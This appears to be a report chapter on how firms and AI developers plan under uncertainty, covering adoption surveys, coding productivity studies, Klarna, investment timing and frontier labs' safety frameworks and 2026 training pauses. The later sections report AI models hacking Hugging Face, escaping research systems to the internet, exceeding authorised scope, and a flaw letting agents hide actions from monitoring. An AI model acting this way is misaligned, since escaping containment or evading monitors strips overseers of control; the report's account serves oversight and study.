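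Executives can partly predict their own firms' sales growth over the next year. In one of the national panels, firms that expected their sales to grow ten percentage points faster than other firms' saw them grow about five points faster. Nobody can yet check executives' three-year forecasts for AI, and some have already changed. Between early 2025 and the following winter, British executives raised their forecasts from 1.5 to 1.9 percent for productivity gains and from 0.8 to 1.4 percent for job losses.

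### Adoption and profits

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey originally asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and in late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from 5 percent in February 2024 to about 10 percent shortly before the change, and was 18 percent in December 2025, after the change. The new wording probably explains more than half of the rise from 5 to 18 percent. On the new question, the share grew to 22 percent over the next eight months.

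The Census figure is still far below the 78 percent that Yotzov and colleagues found for American firms. The Census survey counts a corner shop and a large bank equally, whereas the 78 percent gives more weight to firms with more employees. Yotzov and colleagues also showed executives a list of technologies that included robotics and image processing, which may have reminded some of uses they had forgotten. Neither figure measures how much a firm relies on AI.

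The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilots, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at about 22 percent. Eight in ten respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025.

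Respondents also overestimated how quickly their own organisations would cut jobs because of AI. In 2025, 32 percent expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14 percent reported that it had, and 39 percent expected a reduction in the year ahead. Forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow.

About 6 percent of McKinsey's respondents attribute at least 5 percent of profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group have fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey concludes that companies should transform their businesses instead of just adding tools. It also sells help with such transformations, and two of the report's authors lead QuantumBlack, its AI consulting arm. The flat profit figure is more credible than the advice, because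 McKinsey has little reason to invent a disappointing result. The advice is based on 92 successful respondents, and companies that were already doing well may have had more money and time for a redesign.

### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the main program.

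*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company met its target two months early.

The order itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as that developer used it more. Developers produced about 1.5 times as much as before after three months and twice as much after nine. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer with others there in the same month. By this stricter measure, AI use had raised output by about 46 percent by April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect at only 14 to 18 percent, and chance could explain either result. The researchers think those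 methods understate a gain that grows over time, but its true size remains uncertain.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. They also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

With the extra code, the number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, but that is a weak test of quality because some faults take years to appear.

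Monthly spending on the main coding tool also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. The company placed no limit on what developers could spend and had many recently built systems, where AI helped most. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12 percent and might have been due to chance. Older companies with tighter budgets should therefore expect smaller gains, or allow more than ten months to achieve them.

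### More code, slightly more software

The company's target covered work only up to the pull request, but customers buy the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain reaches that product. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

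| Stage | Output compared with similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work that people still do at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model shows how tight this limit is. If X is the amount of code, H is the human work of checking and finishing it, and both matter equally, output is

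Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with X and H both equal to 1, so that Y is also 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises to 1.24. If code becomes unlimited, output reaches only 1.26. Almost all the benefit of faster coding has already arrived, and further gains have to come from the human stages.

The stages that delay software releases can change. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving people to the work that now causes delays, such as merging and maintaining software. AI may also learn to do more of the checking. The estimate for releases may already be somewhat low, since it leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone because they cannot release software directly.

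The number of new apps rose in three of four large app marketplaces after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study mainly covers public projects and consumer apps, so it misses software that companies build for their own use, where AI might save money.

### The productivity J-curve

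Some companies may be paying for reorganisation that has yet to benefit them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major technology has to train its staff, change its procedures and clean up its data. Official statistics count the hours this takes but not most of what it creates, so measured productivity falls or grows slowly at first. When the firm starts to benefit from the changes, measured productivity rises above its old level, and the graph looks like a J.

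A firm's output during the change can be written as

output = 100 × (1 − r) × (1 + g)

where r is the share of working time that goes into reorganising and g is how much more the remaining time produces. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Time spent reorganising | Gain in the remaining time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 93 |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 105 |
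| 3 | 0% | 20% | 120 |

A manager who judged this project after a year would cancel it. Rapid progress in AI makes the decision harder, because better tools can make the first reorganisation obsolete. If the firm had to start again in year 2, its output would stay near 93, and if it restarted every year, it would never reach the gains. Factories that switched to electricity faced less of this risk, because they could assume that motors would change little from one year to the next.

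Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers that adopted AI, especially older firms, became less productive in the short term, though this was before generative AI was widespread. At the software company, by contrast, output rose from the start, but spending and reviewers' workload also increased, and the company's target measured neither.

The flat profits in McKinsey's survey fit a J-curve, but they would look the same if AI were worth little to those firms. A manager can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result. One safeguard is to write down, before the project starts, when the gains should appear and what would count as failure.

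### Klarna's customer service

Hinton expects AI to take over in call centres, and the Swedish payments company Klarna was early in trying this. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

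Klarna had also largely stopped hiring. Its workforce fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the prospectus for its share sale. Klarna's AI assistant accounts for at most part of that fall, because the company outsourced much of its customer service and those agents were not on its payroll.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had lowered quality by giving too much weight to cost. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, starting with a small pilot in which they worked remotely with flexible hours. Siemiatkowski promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

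Klarna kept its AI assistant even after it went back on the idea that customers rarely needed people, so the many accounts that say it abandoned AI are wrong. In November 2025 the company reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, while its total workforce had shrunk to about 2,900. Nearly all these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares for much of this period and had reason to present itself as a leader in AI.

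The first month's results were a poor basis for a staffing plan, because an assistant that answers simple questions well can match people on average customer satisfaction while handling difficult problems badly. But the mistake was fairly quick to correct, since training a new customer service agent takes weeks, not the many years a radiologist needs.

### Invest now, wait or run a trial

Economists place a value on the option to decide later. Suppose an AI system costs $10 million to install. There is an even chance that it suits the company's work and brings in $18 million, including $4 million in the first year. Otherwise it brings in only $4 million. After a year, the company will know from other firms' experience which case is true.

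- **Invest now.** The expected profit is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 4 − 10 = $1 million.
- **Wait a year.** The company buys only if the system suits it, but misses the first year's $4 million. The expected profit is 0.5 × (18 − 4 − 10) = $2 million.
- **Run a trial.** A trial costs $0.5 million and prepares the staff, so the company misses only $2 million of the gains. The expected profit is 0.5 × (18 − 2 − 10) − 0.5 = $2.5 million.

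Investing now is profitable on average, and a company that considered only that choice would go ahead. It would earn more by waiting, because waiting avoids a $6 million loss in the bad case. In general, waiting is better than investing now if

(1 − p) × (I − B) + p × (I − J) > p × D

where p is the chance that the system suits the company, I is its price now, J is its price next year, B is what it brings in if it does not suit, and D is what the company loses by starting a year late. The left side is the loss avoided plus the money saved if the price falls. The right side is the expected cost of delay.

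Faster progress in AI increases both the benefit of waiting and the cost of delay. Next year's system will be cheaper or better, but competitors who start now will also get further ahead. The table covers different prices and costs of delay, on the assumption that a trial always halves the cost of delay.

| Case | Price next year | Cost of delay | Invest now | Wait | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
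| Slow change | $10m | $4m | $1m | $2m | $2.5m |
| Prices fall quickly | $6m | $4m | $1m | $4m | $4.5m |
| Prices fall quickly and rivals pull ahead | $6m | $12m | $1m | 0 | $2.5m |

Companies will wait if they consider only falling prices and invest at once if they consider only their rivals. The trial gives the best result in all three cases, and its advantage over waiting is largest when delay does the most harm.

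That result depends on the trial being accurate. At the software company, a three-month trial would have measured about half the gain developers reached after nine months. Klarna's first month, by contrast, made the assistant look better than it was. Trials also tend to use willing staff and tidy data, and the tool may have changed by the time the company decides. Some reorganisations can't be tested on a small scale, because a department can't easily run two billing systems or two chains of command at once.

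### Scenario planning in firms

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, argued in his newsletter One Useful Thing in 2024 that few organisations accounted for continued AI progress, even when planning a decade or more ahead. He wants them to prepare for four futures: AI stops improving, improves steadily, improves exponentially, or reaches AGI.

Mollick gives several reasons why managers don't plan for AI. Public debate focuses on superintelligence, which seems impossible to plan for, so managers don't plan at all. Many have tried only weak or outdated tools. AI also fails at some easy tasks, which lets people dismiss what it does well. He estimates that it takes about ten hours of use to understand what a leading system can do. The average executive in Yotzov and colleagues' survey would need almost seven weeks to use AI for that long, and a developer may have released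 a better model by then.

The technology publisher O'Reilly compares two futures. In one, AI soon does most cognitive work and transforms the economy within the decade. In the other, it spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. O'Reilly looks for strategies that work in both:

- Don't build a product that is profitable only while investors subsidise the price of AI.
- Run routine work on small, efficient models, in case computing power becomes scarce.
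- Compete on data and working methods that other firms lack, because AI models themselves may become cheap and interchangeable.

This is sensible advice for a software firm, which loses little by following it if the feared future never comes. But it mostly protects against AI that is expensive or disappointing. A firm could follow all of it and still have no plan for AI that does most of its employees' work, or for customers who use AI instead of buying from the firm. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had already decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI.

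O'Reilly also distrusts surveys of corporate attitudes, because companies adopt technology gradually and then suddenly. That concern applies to the executives' forecasts, which mostly assume that the slow start will continue. O'Reilly recommends watching for signs of which future is arriving, such as widespread job losses or measurable returns from AI projects. Like vaguely worded government triggers, most of these signs have no threshold. A company could set one by testing AI on its own work. For example, an insurer might agree to review its hiring plan within a month if AI correctly settles 90 percent of a fixed sample of old claims, including the difficult ones.

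Evidence that scenario planning improves results is limited. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) rated how well large European firms prepared for the future in 2008 and compared their results seven years later. The best-prepared firms were 33 percent more profitable than the average. But well-managed firms may both plan better and earn more, and the rating covered much more than scenarios. In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made the students' choices depend less on how a problem was worded. This supports using scenarios to test a decision, but does not show that companies using them will handle AI better.

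## How AI developers plan for their own systems

AI developers can test a new model months before their customers use it, but they don't know when a dangerous capability will appear either. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore relied mainly on if-then commitments, which tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do rather than to a date. In 2026 their models reached or approached some of the capability levels described in these commitments, and both companies began rewriting the commitments.

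### If-then commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI's second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
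|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with only basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
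| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must secure it during development and generally needs safeguards against severe harm before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs those safeguards during development too. The 2025 version did not specify the safeguards for the Critical level, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

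OpenAI tests its own models, and a group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want governments to check and enforce developers' commitments, because voluntary restraint tends to fail under competition.

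An if-then commitment needs no forecast. A company that promised new safeguards by 2028 would be too late if the capability appeared in 2026, and might have spent the money too early if it appeared in 2035. But the company still has to have the safeguards ready when a model needs them. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by requiring a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests had to warn of danger early enough to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective computing power. If that power grows g-fold a year and the buffer is b, the warning time in years is

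log(b) / log(g)

If growth is tenfold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about nine months. Anthropic activated its first set of stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy. It was still building them in October 2024, more than a year after publication, though it may not have needed to hurry.

The buffer was also hard to put into practice. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between its regular evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. At the fastest rate METR has measured, time horizons would roughly quadruple in those six months.

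### Anthropic's promise to pause

If Anthropic's safeguards were not ready, its original policy also required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) explained that thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such long studies finish.

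Anthropic's threshold for AI research has a similar problem. One part covers AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace is close to that level, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already said in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out having crossed a lower threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research.

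Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the highest levels alone. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies. The company had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models reached those levels, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" as well.

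The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals that the company grades itself on. It also requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. Its rivals have the same freedom, so the clarification gives outsiders little to rely on.

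Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. The LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had on more than a dozen occasions described the policy as binding.

The policy worked better for safeguards that were practical for Anthropic to build than for its promise to pause. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards without being certain that its models required them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Pausing would have put Anthropic at a much greater disadvantage than building safeguards did, because competitors could have continued. Anthropic withdrew the promise before any situation required it to pause.

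### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. On 7 August it could no longer rule out that its next major model, Astra, had reached the Critical level (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The release began two days later.

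OpenAI's seven months was about a third of the time between Anthropic's first policy and its ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI could move faster because it was building on cyber safeguards it had strengthened with each release since February. Even so, it decided Astra was safe enough to release only 25 days after its warning about the model.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent would have to get past other safeguards, such as software that watches for misuse. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

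It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule during development. The 2025 framework called for development to halt at the Critical threshold until the company had specified suitable safeguards. In August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. This complied with the rule if "cannot rule out" does not count as reaching the threshold, or if the new requirements counted as the specified safeguards. The framework can reasonably be read either way, and OpenAI's leadership had the final decision.

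OpenAI now says it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework. It was still using the existing levels on 5 November, when it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical and released it to selected customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists OpenAI's main pauses. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the score it receives.

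| What prompted it | What stopped | How long | How OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Fresh judgement |
| The hack and the early evidence about Astra | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Fresh judgement |
| Astra might be Critical | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Varied by project | A prior threshold prompted it, but OpenAI chose what to stop |
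| A research model gained limited internet access in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Fresh judgement |

None of these pauses stopped all of the company's work. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Also in August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

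OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network before restarting.

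In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed that the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters had reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks before that report, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model so far. A good alignment result for one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will be aligned.

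Most of these decisions responded to what models had done, but the frameworks' main thresholds are based on capability. A company could know that a model was High in cybersecurity, apply the required safeguards, and still have no rule for when to stop after an accident. The safeguards also had gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before the July hack, the company focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

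OpenAI has since added a more precise if-then commitment, with an observable trigger, named teams and a deadline. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

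OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and admitted that rigorous safety cases would be harder to write for AI because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

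### Spending and demand

Developers also revise their business plans quickly. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.

The two figures cover different periods. If OpenAI had spread the $1.4 trillion evenly, it would have spent about $875 billion in the first five years, so the new figure looks like a cut of almost a third. If it had planned to spend most of the money after 2030, there may have been no cut. An electricity company deciding whether to build a power line would need to know which is true, because a line begun in 2026 might not open until after 2030.

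Anthropic made the opposite mistake. It had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, Amodei said in remarks that Clubic reported in May. Over one quarter, those rates mean

10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 and 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0

so demand at the end of the quarter was about two-thirds higher than planned. A company that discovers such a gap cannot build a data centre in time, so it has to rent capacity from others or limit what its customers can use. Anthropic knew more about its product than any outside forecaster and still misjudged demand within three months.

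### Slowing down to gain time

Developers could lengthen the warning time by slowing down, instead of shortening lead times. Amodei argued for slowing down in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to placing the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

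How much time a slowdown gains depends on when it starts. If a capability is T years away at the present pace, and developers begin to work k times more slowly when w years remain, it arrives after

(T − w) + k × w

years. Suppose the capability is two years away and a law to deal with it takes three. If developers halve their pace immediately, they have four years, and the law is ready a year early. If they wait until one year remains, the law is just in time. If they wait until six months remain, the capability arrives after two and a half years and the law is late. A slowdown that begins only when the danger is obvious may therefore gain too little, and it helps only if legislators use the extra time.

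The pauses of 2026 were far too short for this purpose, because eleven days is enough time to repair a network but not to pass a law or train a specialist.

The most serious objection is that if one company stops, its rivals can overtake it, and the world may reach the same capability at almost the same time with a less careful developer in the lead. GO-Science estimates that open-weight models follow the best closed ones by about three months, which suggests that a company pausing alone for longer could lose its lead altogether. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause, less than seven months before Amodei's essay. The two positions are compatible because Amodei was asking the whole industry to coordinate, but his proposal depends on agreement from companies that do not see the need. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied three days later that an industry-wide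 slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

Any agreement would also be hard to enforce. On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord could make companies' safety work easier to check, but that would not in itself slow development. Even a real pause can be hard to verify from outside. For three weeks in October, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements could have believed that its training was still on hold.

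Slowing down also delays benefits. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. If OpenAI had delayed the model, those flaws might have stayed open longer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's limits on Astra prevent some legitimate defensive work. In medicine, a year's delay could likewise mean many more deaths if AI speeds up research as much as Amodei expects.

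Restricting access can preserve part of the benefit. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to vetted security researchers first, so defenders had a chance to fix flaws before attackers could use the same tool. This works less well for risks inside the developer that come from training itself, and the head start lasts only until rivals release something similar.

Outside scrutiny has made more progress than any plan to slow down. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.
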